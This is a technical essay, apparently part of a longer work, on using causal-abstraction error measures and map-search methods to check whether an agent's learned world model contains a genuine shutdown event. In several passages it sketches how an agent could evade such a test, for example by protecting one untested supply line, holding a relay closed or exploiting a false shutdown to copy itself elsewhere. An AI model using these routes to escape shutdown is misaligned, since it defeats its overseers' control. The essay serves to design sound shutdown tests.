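The exact check rejects a candidate whether it fails one comparison in a million or all of them. This does little harm with handwritten binary relay models. But a world model that an agent has learned from data will almost never pass the exact check, so the tester needs to know how far a candidate falls short.

Some of the mismatch comes from learning. The warehouse agent's model may predict that opening both relays stops the agent with probability 0.98, while in the role model it stops every time. Some comes from the warehouse itself, where a computer may run for a few seconds after the power is cut, on the charge left in its power supply. The state map can also magnify small errors. If it counts a line as dead below 10 volts, and the model predicts 10.1 volts where the true value is 9.9, the 0.2-volt error reverses the value of $S$. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern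 (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, point out that the distance between two low-level states may be unrelated to the distance between their translations. They hold that high-level models in science are generally only approximate, but can still be extremely useful, as the ideal gas law is for real gases.

### Four ways of adding up errors

Beckers and Halpern's exact condition requires two routes to end in the same state. To relax it, Beckers and colleagues start from a metric $d$, a function that gives the distance between any two states of the role model. For context $u$ and intervention $i$, the error is the distance between the ends of the two routes:

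$$e(u,i)=d\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\;M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big).$$

The worst-case distance is the largest error over all allowed interventions and contexts, with the most favourable translation of contexts:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i,\,u}\;e(u,i).$$

If this number is at most $\alpha$, the role model is a *τ-α approximate abstraction* of the world model. With $\alpha=0$, the definition is equivalent to τ-abstraction.

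When the contexts have probabilities, one can take the expected error over contexts and keep the maximum over interventions:

$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{i}\;\sum_u \Pr(u)\,e(u,i).$$

Here $\tau_U$ must also translate the world model's probabilities for contexts into those of the role model. A designer who can live with small errors but fears large ones might prefer the probability of an error of at least $\beta$:

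$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_i\;\Pr\big(\{u: e(u,i)\ge\beta\}\big).$$

Beckers and colleagues write this measure out only for two models with the same variables, and say that the version for abstractions is analogous.

Their last measure takes account of how people carry out a high-level intervention. The running example is a climate model by Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues, which reduces maps of wind speed and sea temperature over the equatorial Pacific to one wind variable and one temperature variable. One value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. Many different wind maps would count as setting the wind variable to a given value, and some are far more likely than others. An *intervention distribution* $\Pr(i\mid j)$ gives the probability that the high-level intervention $j$ takes the low-level form $i$, and the measure averages over these forms:

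$$\min_{\tau_U}\;\max_{j}\;\sum_u\Pr(u)\sum_i\Pr(i\mid j)\,e(u,i).$$

Beckers and colleagues also give an everyday example. One could bring a room to an average of 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan will almost certainly warm it evenly.

All four measures score predictions. A more common way to compare causal models is to count the arrows on which their graphs differ, but that would be useless here because the graph runs from the button to shutdown to activity whether $S$ means that both relays are open or that at least one is.

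### The OR map under each measure

Let $d$ be the number of variables that the role model predicts wrongly. The OR map classifies the agent as shut down when at least one of the two parallel relays is open. Its worst-case distance is 1, because only the activity is wrong in each failure. If every intervention and context has equal weight, its mean error is 24/162, or about 0.15. If testers only press and release the button, its worst-case and mean errors are both 0.

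The zero means that no formula can make up for interventions missing from the test. The mean has a different weakness. Suppose any one of forty parallel lines can power the agent, and a candidate reads only the first thirty-nine. If line 40 alone stays live, the candidate indicates a shutdown while the agent keeps running. A sampler that is equally likely to leave each variable alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1 would produce such a case about once in 130 million comparisons. The mean error is then practically zero, but the worst-case distance is still 1. To keep working, an agent would only have to protect that one line.

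The measures of Beckers and colleagues all take a maximum over interventions, so none of them is the plain mean, but they still differ a good deal. The table compares the OR map with the earlier case of a relay whose wire from the button can break, assuming that the wire is broken one time in a thousand. The row with an intervention distribution assumes that staff force a shutdown with a lever that should open both parallel relays, that one of the relays sticks in 4 cases out of 100, and that nobody sets a single relay by itself.

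| Measure | OR map | Wire that can break |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case over interventions and contexts | 1 | 2 |
| Expected error over contexts, for the worst intervention | 1 | 0.002 |
| Probability of an error of at least 1, for the worst intervention | 1 | 0.001 |
| Expected error with an intervention distribution | 0.04 | 0.002 |
| Worst case if testers only press and release the button | 0 | 2 |

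Scoring by the worst case alone ranks the rare broken wire below the OR map, because a failed press makes both shutdown and activity wrong. Scoring by the intervention distribution makes the OR map look nearly harmless, under the assumption that relays stick by chance. That assumption fails if the agent can reach a relay and hold it closed.

A shutdown test must therefore take the maximum error over everything the agent could bring about, but it can average over what chance decides. The expected error over contexts does both. It gives the OR map the full error of 1 and the wire a score proportional to how often it breaks. But the tester must then be sure that only chance breaks the wire. If the agent could cut it, the interventions must include cutting it, and the wire's score rises to 2.

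There are still good reasons to use averages. Beckers and colleagues observe that the point of an abstraction is often to leave out rare boundary cases, and a maximum lets one absurd case, like the superheated corner, decide the score. Averages also distinguish candidates that a maximum scores the same. Reading $S$ from a single parallel relay has a worst-case distance of 1, just like OR, but its mean error is 12/162, half that of OR. A program that searches for a good map needs these differences to measure its progress. Sampling can also estimate an average, but it may miss the case with the largest error. It seems sensible to use averages to search for candidates and a maximum over interventions to accept one.

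### What the distance should count

Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of $d$ to the user, since researchers who look at the same data may care about different variables. Counting wrong variables, the obvious choice for shutdown, favors the worse reading of $S$ in the warehouse with two relays in series. Reading $S$ from relay 2 is better because the agent then always stops when $S=1$, but its worst-case distance is 2, compared with 1 for relay 1. When someone opens relay 1 by hand while the button is up, relay 2 also opens and the agent stops. The role model predicts neither, so it gets two variables wrong when $S$ is read from relay 2. If $S$ is read from relay 1 instead, only the activity is ever wrong, but in one of those errors the agent keeps running even though $S=1$.

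The designers can build their priorities into the metric. Call a state with $S=1$ and $A=1$ a false shutdown. The designers can set the distance between a false shutdown and any state that is not one to 10, and the distance between any other two different states to 1. These distances form a metric and satisfy the triangle inequality (a detour is never shorter than the direct way). Over the interventions that leave the agent's activity alone, relay 1 now scores 10 and relay 2 scores 1. The restriction is necessary because a tester who forces the activity to 1 can produce a false shutdown with either relay.

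### Comparing distributions

Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, object to putting any metric on outcomes. They argue that a metric forces modellers to rate the importance of high-level variables they have only just invented. Choosing one also takes detailed knowledge of what the model is for, and someone with that knowledge could judge the model directly by the actions it recommends. They propose comparing probability distributions over states instead, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure from information theory.

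Rischel and Weichwald explain the divergence with a game. One player chooses an intervention and tosses a fair coin. Depending on the toss, the player either carries out the intervention in the real system and measures the result, or draws a result from the model. The other player learns the intervention and the result, states a probability that the result is real, and earns points by a logarithmic rule. The divergence is the best possible average score. It is 0 bits if the real and model distributions are the same and 1 bit if they never overlap. Rischel and Weichwald use its square root as the distance, partly because the error of successive abstractions is then at most the sum of their individual errors. They define the error of an abstraction as the largest such distance over all high-level interventions. Like Beckers and colleagues, they weight the ways of carrying out each intervention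 by their probability.

With the sticking lever and the OR map, the role model predicts that the agent always stops, but in the world model it stops 96 times in 100. The divergence is about 0.02 bits, so a player could hardly tell the two apart. The distance is about 0.14.

Their objections matter less for shutdown than for exploratory science, because the designers wrote the role model before the search began and know what they want it for. The divergence also doesn't let designers count some mistakes as worse than others. A model that is always wrong about whether the agent is running gets the same distance, 1, as a model that is always wrong about a status lamp.

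### Consistent maps that lose information

A small error does not guarantee a useful abstraction. Zennaro and colleagues compare a detailed model of lung cancer with a two-variable model in which smoking affects a health index, and find an inconsistency of about 0.385. A model with one variable that can take only one value has an inconsistency of 0, because it makes no predictions that could be wrong.

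One way to measure the information a map loses is to translate in both directions between the low-level and high-level models. Many low-level states can translate to the same high-level state, so when translating back down, the probability is spread evenly over them. Using both directions gives four measures, which differ in where the intervention starts and where the results are compared.

| Measure | Intervention starts in | Results compared in |
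|---|---|---|
| Interventional consistency | low-level model | high-level model |
| Interventional information loss | low-level model | low-level model |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | high-level model | high-level model |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | high-level model | low-level model |

Information loss is always at least as large as each of the other three measures. In the parallel-relay model, the AND map, which passed the exact check, has an inconsistency of 0 but an information loss of about 0.68. On an ordinary day both relays are closed, but the role model retains only $S=0$. Translating that back down gives equal probability to "both closed", "only relay 1 open" and "only relay 2 open". The lost detail isn't needed to apply the shutdown rule, but a technician looking for a stuck relay would need it.

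A simulation by Zennaro and colleagues shows how a map can be consistent but lose information needed for later predictions. They compared a map chosen to minimize inconsistency with one chosen to minimize information loss. The consistent map reproduced the health index almost perfectly, with probabilities of 0.600 and 0.797 for the two settings of smoking, against 0.607 and 0.797 from the detailed model. They then replaced part of the detailed model with the coarse one and predicted car accidents, further down the causal chain. The detailed model gave accident probabilities of 0.679 and 0.766, compared with 0.256 and 0.341 using the consistent map and 0.427 and 0.680 using the map chosen for low information loss. The consistent map had merged health states that mattered for driving.

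Consistency is the relevant measure for a shutdown rule that only reads $S$ from the world model. Information loss matters if the agent also plans with the role model and feeds the results back into its world model. The superresolution information loss would be a poor acceptance criterion because it averages over the ways of carrying out an intervention. If a shutdown is equally likely to open both relays, only relay 1, or only relay 2, the OR map scores 0.68 on this loss but 1 on consistency.

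None of the four measures covers variables outside the map. If the role model lacks the clause about successors, a successor's activity is a leftover variable. A halt order that leaves the successor running can then have an error of 0 on every measure.

### Which metrics detect bad abstractions

In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026), Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues tested more than thirty metrics on ten simulated systems, each paired with a high-level model known to be correct. Some of these models came from physics or biology, such as the ideal gas law for a box of particles, the standard predator–prey equations for a population of simulated animals, and the heat equation for diffusing particles. In other pairs, people had built the low-level system to implement the high-level model, as with a binary adder, the 6502 processor, and a small neural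 network compiled from a known sorting program. The researchers then deliberately broke each pair, for example by replacing an exclusive-or with an "or" in the adder, fixing one bit of the processor's accumulator at 0, or reading the output of a gene network from the wrong cells. A good metric should give the intact pairs an error near zero and the broken ones a clearly higher error.

Metrics that compare outputs without intervening inside the system, or that measure how much information its internal states contain, did not reliably separate the two groups. Metrics based on causal abstraction did best and applied to the most systems. Six more experiments tested failures that ordinary observation does not reveal. In one, an intermediate variable has four possible values but naturally takes only two. The wrong model fails only on a value that does not occur naturally, much as the OR map fails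 only when the relays differ. In another, two variables outside the map open a backup path to the output only when their values differ.

Only the causal abstraction error (CAE), a family of scores that Méloux and colleagues introduce, detected all six failures. It averages the error over sampled interventions, some of which disturb variables outside the map. Since the explanation treats those variables as irrelevant, any effect they have counts as an error. Without these disturbances, CAE missed the backup path and a hidden influence on the prey population. Interchange intervention accuracy, a score designed for neural networks, detected only two of the six.

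For a shutdown test, this supports disturbing the leftover variables, such as the wire from the button, even though setting them corresponds to no intervention in the high-level model. The evidence comes mainly from the constructed experiments, because most of the ten systems have no leftover variables. Only the gene network clearly has them, and the appendices are inconsistent about whether the adder does. However, in the experiment with values that never occur, disturbing the leftover variables raised the correct model's error and made the wrong model harder to pick out.

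About 30 sampled interventions were enough to detect most of the broken pairs. One version of CAE draws the high-level intervention first and then a low-level way to carry it out. With forty supply lines, random settings almost never force a shutdown, but this version can draw "set $S$ to 1" directly. Rare errors still take many interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues compiled sorting networks for sequences of 2 to 15 items and paired each with a wrong model that errs only when the first item is the smallest. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the length of the sequence, and so to the rarity of the error. At that rate, a sampler that sets the lines at random would need about 400 million comparisons for a 95 per cent chance of exposing the candidate that ignores line 40.

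The study used the average in all its CAE experiments, so it does not settle whether to use averages or maxima. Its broken pairs also contain faults and noise, not an agent that looks for the one intervention the testers missed.

### Choosing a threshold

The only value of $\alpha$ that the theory fixes is zero, which means an exact match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that valid abstractions should score no more than 0.10 on a normalized metric and invalid ones no less than 0.15, but they chose these limits because of how the metrics behaved on their own benchmark. In the parallel-relay model, reading $S$ from one relay has a mean error of about 0.07 and would count as valid, although it indicates a shutdown while the agent is still running on the other path. The OR map's 0.148 falls between the limits. If the tester instead samples much as Méloux and colleagues do, first drawing how many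 variables to set and then which ones, the OR map's mean error becomes 0.156, and it counts as invalid even though the map and the warehouse are the same.

A threshold chosen for one metric doesn't apply to another either. With the sticking lever, the OR map has an expected error of 0.04 and a Jensen–Shannon distance of 0.14, so it would pass a limit of 0.10 on the first metric and fail it on the second.

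The right threshold also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If accepting a false shutdown event is 99 times as harmful as discarding a real one, the designers should accept a candidate only when the probability that it is false is below 1 per cent. To convert an error score into that probability, they would need the scores of many candidates already known to be good or bad. The benchmark provides these for gases and processors but not for shutdown events.

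The probability of an error of at least $\beta$ partly avoids this difficulty. If the metric puts false shutdowns at distance 10 and $\beta$ is set to 10, $\alpha$ is the highest acceptable probability of a false shutdown under the worst allowed intervention, which designers can reason about. Staff who press the button one day in ten press it about 36 times a year, so an $\alpha$ of 0.001 permits about one false shutdown in 27 years, even if the worst intervention occurs at every press. That rate may be tolerable if the result is a forklift that keeps moving until someone cuts its power, but not if the agent could use a single false shutdown to copy itself to machines outside the warehouse.

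## Finding candidate variables and the map

The exact check and the error scores both start from a given state map. With two relays, a program can try all 16 ways of reading $S$ from the pair. In a learned world model, the designers may not know which variables to read or how to read them. They have to find a candidate realizer, find a map for it, and check that map. These tasks require vastly different amounts of computation, and the role model makes the search for a map require far less than it first appears.

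### How large the search is

Suppose twenty binary variables remain once the designers have located the anchors. They form $2^{20}-1=1{,}048{,}575$ non-empty groups, any of which could be the candidate realizer. A group of $k$ variables has $2^k$ states. A map assigns each state to $S=0$ or $S=1$, so the group has $2^{2^k}$ possible maps. A group of five variables has 32 states and $2^{32}$ maps, about 4.3 billion. There are 15,504 groups of five, which gives about 67 trillion combinations of group and map. For a single group of ten variables, the number of maps has 309 digits.

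Some of these combinations are duplicates, since a map on five variables may ignore three of them. The two constant maps can never pass, because $S$ has to take both values. Removing all of these would still leave too many combinations to search.

### Reading the map off the agent's activity

The role model makes it unnecessary to try the maps one by one. Let $A(u,z)$ be the agent's activity in context $u$ after a tester sets the whole group to state $z$. This intervention translates into $S\leftarrow\tau_S(z)$, and by the equation $A=1-S$ the role model then gives an activity of $1-\tau_S(z)$. The two routes agree only if

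$$\tau_S(z)=1-A(u,z)\qquad\text{for every context }u.$$

The tester has no choice left. A state that stops the agent must mean $S=1$, and a state that leaves it running must mean $S=0$. The procedure for one group is as follows:

1. Set the group to each of its states in each context and record the agent's activity.
2. Reject the group if some state stops the agent in one context but not in another.
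3. Assign $S=1$ to the states that stop the agent and $S=0$ to the rest. Reject the group if either set is empty.
4. Leave the group alone, press and release the button, and reject the group unless $S$ follows the button.
5. Run the full check on the resulting map, including interventions that set the button and the group together.

For the two parallel relays, the first step takes eight runs, one for each of the four relay states in each of two contexts. Only "both open" stops the agent, so the procedure gives the AND map directly. For the two relays in series, "relay 2 open" stops the agent whatever the state of relay 1, so the map has to determine $S$ from relay 2. This map passes every comparison when the group contains both relays and each intervention sets both or neither.

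The saving is large. There are $3^{20}-1$ ways to set some of the twenty variables, about 3.5 billion, and each is one intervention. With two contexts, the first step for groups of every size takes about 7 billion runs, or seven seconds at a billion runs a second. The same search over forty variables would take about 770 years.

The procedure requires the two values of $S$ to have different effects. If the tester only uses contexts where the agent has no orders, the agent is idle whatever the state of the group, and the downstream clause doesn't test the map. Tests of the role model with the variable $W$ for available work therefore have to include contexts where $W=1$.

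A fuller role also reveals groups of variables that don't fit it under any two-valued map. Suppose one register halts the main machine, another halts its successor, and both machines have work to do. The four states of the two registers then have four different effects, but the role allows only two: everything running and everything stopped. If the main machine is halted while the successor runs, for example, the state matches neither value of $S$. The designers must either reject the pair of registers or show that nothing can set one without the other.

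### Grouping states by what they do

Scientists face the same problem when they look for useful variables in raw measurements. Beckers and colleagues describe a climate study by Chalupka and colleagues in which setting the high-level wind variable had to have the same effect on the temperature variable, whichever wind map was used to set it. Two wind maps can therefore share a value of the wind variable only if they affect the temperature variable in the same way.

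In other work, Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona relate this grouping by effect to a grouping by prediction, which puts states together if observing them predicts the same outcome. They prove in their causal coarsening theorem that, apart from coincidental cases, the grouping by effect can merge the prediction groups but never split them. For example, "lamp on" and "lamp off" predict different activity, so they start in separate groups, but setting the status lamp changes nothing, so the two groups merge. A tester can therefore sort states using recorded data, then set one state from each group and observe its effect. But records from an undisturbed warehouse contain no case with only one relay open, so the tester could not use them to sort the states on which AND and OR differ.

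*Neural Causal Abstractions* states a general version of the requirement, called the abstract invariance condition. If two low-level states translate into the same high-level state, then in every context the low-level equations must give results that also match each other after translation. A high-level model that agrees with the low-level one on observations, interventions and counterfactuals exists if and only if the low-level model, or another model with all the same distributions, satisfies this condition.

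The condition can also be used to repair a bad variable such as total cholesterol. In a binary version of that example, the probability of heart disease is 0.9 for people with high LDL and low HDL, and 0.1 for everyone else. Subtracting HDL from LDL, instead of adding them, separates "only LDL high" from "only HDL high" and merges "both high" with "both low", which the condition permits. Grouping states by effect would merge all three low-risk states, leaving a variable with two values. The shutdown procedure also groups states by effect when it treats "no relay open" and "one relay open" as a single value.

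### Which variables belong in the group

The tester can use the world model's causal graph to rule out some groups of variables before running any tests. A variable with no causal path to the agent's activity cannot help stop the agent, so the tester can exclude the lamp. In the role model, pressing the button affects the activity only through shutdown. If a candidate group blocks every path from the button to the activity, this condition holds automatically once the tester sets the group's variables. If the group misses a path, such as the one through the bell that makes a guard lock up the forklifts, the candidate can pass only if that path has no effect.

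The simplest group to try is the direct causes of the activity, excluding those the role model already contains, such as available work. If nothing else influences the activity, this group always satisfies the downstream clause, so only the upstream clause needs testing. Moving the group back towards the button gives more candidates, possibly a great many. For example, if there are forty parallel paths with two relays on each, picking one relay per path gives $2^{40}$ possible groups, each of which cuts every path.

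No variable outside a group may lie on a causal path between two of the group's members. Beckers and colleagues give the example of a chain $X_1\to X_2\to X_3$, in which $X_1$ and $X_3$ form one high-level variable and $X_2$ forms another. Each high-level variable then affects the other, so no model without loops can describe them. *Neural Causal Abstractions* excludes such cases by requiring that no causal path leave a group and return to it. In the warehouse, this rules out any group that contains both a relay and a lamp that lights when the agent is idle, because the agent's activity lies on the causal path between them.

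### What the complexity results cover

A near match can sometimes be split into a false simplification and an exact abstraction. The ideal gas law, for instance, results from pretending that molecules collide without friction and then replacing their average kinetic energy with a temperature. Beckers and colleagues study when such a split is possible and prove two complexity theorems about that question. Both theorems take the state map as given, so neither establishes how much computation it takes to find one.

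The first theorem assumes that the high-level model is an approximate abstraction of the low-level model under a given $\tau$. It then considers two decision problems:

- Can someone change only the equations of the high-level model so that it becomes an exact τ-abstraction of the low-level model?
- Can someone change only the equations of the low-level model so that the existing high-level model becomes an exact τ-abstraction of it?

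The theorem places both problems in nondeterministic time polynomial in $|\mathcal I_L|\times|\mathcal R(\mathcal U_L)|$, the number of allowed low-level interventions times the number of low-level contexts, so a program can quickly verify a correct guess. For the first problem, the guess is a translation of contexts and a causal order of the high-level variables in each context. For the second, it also includes the state that the changed low-level model reaches after each intervention in each context. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it neither provides a fast way to find the guess nor proves that none exists.

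The second theorem covers a constructive $\tau$, where each high-level variable has its own group of low-level variables. A program can always build the changed low-level model without guessing, in time polynomial in the same product, if $\tau$ is surjective, the intervention sets correspond, and there are at least as many low-level contexts as high-level ones. The program takes any surjective translation of contexts, translates each low-level intervention, runs the high-level model, and picks a low-level state that translates into the result. Leftover variables keep fixed values unless an intervention sets them, and setting them affects no other variables.

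This result is less reassuring for a shutdown test than it sounds, because it applies to bad candidates too. The OR map, under which the agent counts as shut down when at least one parallel relay is open, is constructive. It would fit exactly if the equation for the activity were changed to $A=(1-R_1)(1-R_2)$, so that either open relay stops the agent. Fitting this altered warehouse is no evidence that the map fits the actual one. The new equation does suggest a repair, which is to put both relays on a single supply path so that opening either one cuts the current. The OR map would then be correct.

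The first problem can have a negative answer even when $\tau$ is constructive. For example, the chain with $X_1$ and $X_3$ in one group has a constructive map, but no change to the high-level equations can remove the loop. If $\tau$ is not constructive, the second problem can also have a negative answer. Beckers and colleagues show this with three binary variables and a map that records only whether the first two are equal and whether the last two are equal.

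The choice of interventions also affects how much computation is needed. Zennaro and colleagues' loop goes through every ordered pair of disjoint, non-empty variable sets in the high-level model. With $n$ variables, there are $3^n-2^{n+1}+1$ such pairs, which is 12 for the three-variable role, 1,932 for the seven-variable role with successors and a plug, and 57,002 for ten variables. The narrow set, which only pairs each variable with its direct causes, has at most $n$ entries but is not enough to test for shutdown.

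### What "computable" promises

If every variable has finitely many values, an exhaustive search will eventually give the right answer for the given model, relative to the anchors and allowed interventions that people supplied. A polynomial bound doesn't make the search fast, because the product in the theorems can grow exponentially with the number of variables, from 162 for the two relays to more than $10^{20}$ for forty supply lines.

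If the variables are continuous, the program isn't even guaranteed to finish. A tester who tries a thousand voltages learns nothing certain about the voltages in between without knowing something about the equations. Suppose the agent's computer needs 10 watts to run, and its power can change by at most 5 watts per volt. If the tester samples every 0.1 volts, every untested voltage is within 0.05 volts of a sample, so its power is within 0.25 watts of that sample's. If every sample is below 9.75 watts, the computer is off throughout the range. Without a limit on how fast the power changes, the agent could still run in a narrow band of voltages between two samples.

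In very large models, similar assumptions about structure have to replace exhaustive search. A group of forty supply lines has $2^{40}$ states, and testing each in two contexts would take about 37 minutes at a billion runs a second. But if cutting another line can never restart the agent, 41 settings per context are enough: one with every line dead, and forty with only one line live, a different one each time. If the agent stops in the first and runs in the other forty, it runs whenever at least one line is live. A backup generator that starts once thirty lines have failed would violate the assumption, and the 41 settings might not reveal it.

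### Learning a map from samples

Learning algorithms avoid exhaustive search by adjusting a map until its error on data is low. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023) presents one such algorithm, COTA, which learns the state map $\tau$. COTA takes the high-level model as given, as a role test does, but uses only the model's causal graph and samples from it. The user also supplies the low-level graph, low-level samples, a set of interventions and the intervention map $\omega$.

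For each intervention, COTA takes samples from the low-level model after the intervention and from the high-level model after its translation. It then looks for a transport plan, a table of how much probability to move from each low-level state to each high-level state. A move from $x$ to $x'$ costs

$$c_\omega(x,x')=|\mathcal I|-\big|\{\,i\in\mathcal I:\ x\text{ agrees with }i\text{ and }x'\text{ agrees with }\omega(i)\,\}\big|.$$

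Suppose there are three interventions on the parallel relays: doing nothing, opening both, and closing both. A state with both relays open is consistent with doing nothing and with opening both. The cost of moving it is 1 to a state with $S=1$ and 2 to a state with $S=0$.

Transport plans for different interventions must be consistent with one another, because one causal model generates all the low-level distributions and another generates all the high-level ones. COTA therefore penalizes plans that violate the formula for deriving the distribution after an intervention from the distribution without one. Another term speeds up the computation by favouring plans that spread probability out. COTA minimizes a weighted sum of these terms and averages the resulting plans. The final map gives each low-level state a probability for every high-level state, rather than matching it to just one. Felekis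 and colleagues prove that the objective is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

COTA was tested by leaving out one intervention at a time and measuring the Jensen–Shannon error on it. In the first test, smoking causes tar deposits, which cause cancer, and the high-level model leaves out the tar. COTA's error was 0.010, compared with 0.013 when the plans were independent of each other. The reported uncertainties overlap, so the causal penalty made little clear difference. The cost function mattered much more. Counting the positions at which two states differ, instead of using $c_\omega$, raised the error to 0.087. But when the only interventions set tar to 0 or 1, the simple count did better, with an error of 0.229 against 0.249, because two interventions give $c_\omega$ too little information.

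Felekis and colleagues tested their method, COTA, on measurements from two laboratories that make battery electrodes. One laboratory recorded the output at several places and the other recorded a single value. The researchers used the learned map to convert the detailed data and add them to the coarse data. They then predicted coarse outputs for a machine setting that was left out of the coarse training data but still included in the converted data. The mean squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.22 for the earlier method from *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, which needs both models in full. In a harder test that also left the setting out of the converted data, the errors were 0.80 and 1.22. However, COTA also had the lower error, 1.40 against 1.86, when the training set contained no converted data. The map cannot explain that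 difference, so it may not explain all of the others.

A shutdown test needs $\omega$, but the correct $\omega$ depends on the map that the designers are looking for. The anchors offer a way around this. Suppose the tester forbids moves between states that disagree about the button or the activity, and includes the intervention that opens relay 1 alone. When nobody presses the button, relay 2 stays closed and the agent keeps running. If the tester translates the intervention as "do nothing", the only high-level state with the button up and the agent active has $S=0$, so the plan must assign $S=0$ to the low-level state, as the AND map does. If the tester instead translates it as $S\leftarrow1$, the role model produces no state with the button up and the agent active. No permitted plan then exists, so the tester can tell that the translation is wrong.

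COTA learns nothing about states that never appear in the samples, since they carry no probability to move. Its running time grows with the cube of $D$, the number of joint states in the larger model, times $\log D$. Twenty binary variables have about a million joint states, so COTA would need roughly $10^{19}$ steps. Felekis and colleagues note that faster algorithms can reduce the growth to the square of $D$, or about $10^{12}$ steps here, but $D$ still doubles with every added binary variable.

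### Learning the high-level model

In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, the user supplies the groups of variables and values, and the method derives or learns the high-level equations. If the low-level model is fully known, the derivation is short. The high-level model keeps the same exogenous variables. To compute a high-level variable, the algorithm picks any low-level values that translate into the given inputs, runs the low-level equations for that variable's group, and translates the result. The abstract invariance condition ensures that every choice of low-level values gives the same high-level result.

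Designers who already have a role model could use this to diagnose a failed candidate. In the warehouse with the bell and the guard, if they group the relays with the AND map and derive the equation for the activity, they get $A=(1-S)(1-B)$ instead of the role model's $A=1-S$. The extra factor shows that a press also stops the agent by a route that bypasses the relays, which they could not learn from a rejection alone.

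If the low-level equations are unknown, the method trains one neural network for each high-level variable on samples. Samples alone are not enough. In one example, a cancer drug comes in two doses, wealthy patients are more likely to take both, and the drug helps only them. Among patients who took both doses, 85 per cent recover, but if doctors gave both doses to everyone, 50 per cent would recover. A high-level model that merges the doses into one treatment variable can reproduce all the recorded frequencies and still predict 85 per cent for the intervention. *Neural Causal Abstractions* proves that a match on observations almost never carries over to interventions. The user must therefore also supply a causal graph over the groups of low-level variables. A variant of the method learns how to represent each variable's values, so it can be used on images, where nobody could list the value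 groups by hand.

All of these methods require someone to name the high-level variables. In *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) also learn these variables, using only low-level data. They assume that the low-level variables influence one another through a small number of hidden factors. Each factor takes its value from some low-level variables and drives others. The matrix of arrows between low-level variables is therefore a product of two smaller matrices, one showing which variables feed each factor and the other showing which variables each factor drives. Saulus and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the model over the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model.

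The parallel relays have this structure. One factor takes its value from the button and drives both relays, and another takes its value from both relays and drives the agent's activity. The second factor is where a designer would look for shutdown. The factorization is unique because each factor has at least one variable that feeds only it and at least one that it alone drives. Saulus and colleagues call such variables anchors, in a different sense from the anchor variables of a role model. Only the arrows are unique, because any one-to-one relabelling of a factor's values fits the data equally well. The method also allows a factor to have more than two values, so the second factor's values would still have to be grouped by effect to give a yes-or-no variable for shutdown.

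The method learns the factors by adjusting a graph and a set of equations to make the observed and interventional data as probable as possible. Constraints keep the graph sparse and free of loops, and ensure that each factor has its two exclusive variables. Saulus and colleagues tested this on simulated systems of 16 to 128 variables with 3 to 8 factors. For each system, they trained 60 versions and, among those that met the constraints, kept the one that best predicted held-out data. When the equations into the factors, the equations out of them, or both were linear, the learned factors had an average correlation of 0.83 with the true ones. When both sets were nonlinear, the average correlation fell to 0.63, although a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships gave 0.79 for 64 variables and 0.70 for 16.

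Saulus and colleagues also tried the method on five small neural networks that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. They gave it the activity of 96 neurons and asked for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On the nonlinear measure, the factors scored 0.72 for the relevant concepts and 0.07 for irrelevant ones, such as divisibility by 7. Divisibility by 3 was much harder to find, at 0.32. They point out that low agreement is hard to interpret, since the network may have learned some other strategy. Likewise, if a search for shutdown finds no factor that fits the role, the world model may lack the event, or the method may have divided the variables badly.

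The user must also specify the number of factors, which nobody knows for an agent's learned model. If the number is too small, shutdown may be merged with something else. The method also does not use the button or the activity, although the designers have already located both. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models*, which Saulus and colleagues mention, does learn a small high-level model around a known target variable. With the agent's activity as the target, it would look for the causes of stopping. But it uses shift interventions, which add an amount to a variable and leave its other causes in place. The clause that shutdown stops the agent is instead about setting $S$ regardless of what would otherwise have determined it.

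## Applying the test to a neural network

So far the world model has been a list of variables that a tester can read and set. A trained agent is more likely to contain a neural network, which turns its input into successive layers of numbers, called activations, and turns the last layer into an output. None of these numbers has a label such as "supply cut". A network can also contain a shutdown event in two senses, and the tester needs to distinguish them before starting the search.

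### Mechanism and prediction

A network is itself a causal system. An equation determines each activation, and a tester can overwrite an activation and see how the output changes. On the mechanism reading, the tester checks whether some group of activations plays the shutdown role in producing the network's own output, meaning that a button press sets them and they make the agent stop. A network's predictions may also represent a different causal system, such as the warehouse. On the prediction reading, the tester looks for a shutdown event in the warehouse as the network predicts it.

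A network can contain a shutdown mechanism without modelling shutdown, or model shutdown without containing the mechanism. Suppose a controller network drives the forklifts, and pressing the button raises one activation that suppresses every motor command. On the mechanism reading, that activation plays the shutdown role. But the controller may make no predictions, or it may have a separate part that predicts work will continue after someone cuts the supply. Suppose another network has learned from years of warehouse logs to forecast the next hour. It correctly forecasts that the forklifts will stop if its input specifies that both parallel relays will open, and that they will carry on if only one will. These forecasts fit the model of the shutdown role, but the network keeps producing them after someone presses the button.

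Causal order inside the forecasting network can differ from causal order in the warehouse. The network may infer a shutdown from a camera image of idle forklifts beside a pile of orders. The activations that record inactivity then cause the activations that record shutdown, even though shutdown causes inactivity in the warehouse. A tester who expected the two causal orders to match would reject a correct world model.

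A rule in the agent's utility function refers to an event in the world model, so the rule needs a match on the prediction reading. But if the world model is a network, software must compute the value of $S$ from the network's activations. The designers therefore also need to know which activations carry the predicted value of $S$, and they can establish this only by intervening on the network.

### Swapping activations between two inputs

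*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) uses the term "what-then-where" for the strategy of proposing an algorithm and then searching a network for where it happens. The role model can serve as the proposed algorithm. The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's state on one input with the same part of its state on another.

Consider a controller with two inputs, the button $B$ and the available work $W$. The role model is $S=B$ and $A=W(1-S)$. The network has one layer with two activations,

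$$H_1=W+B,\qquad H_2=W-B,$$

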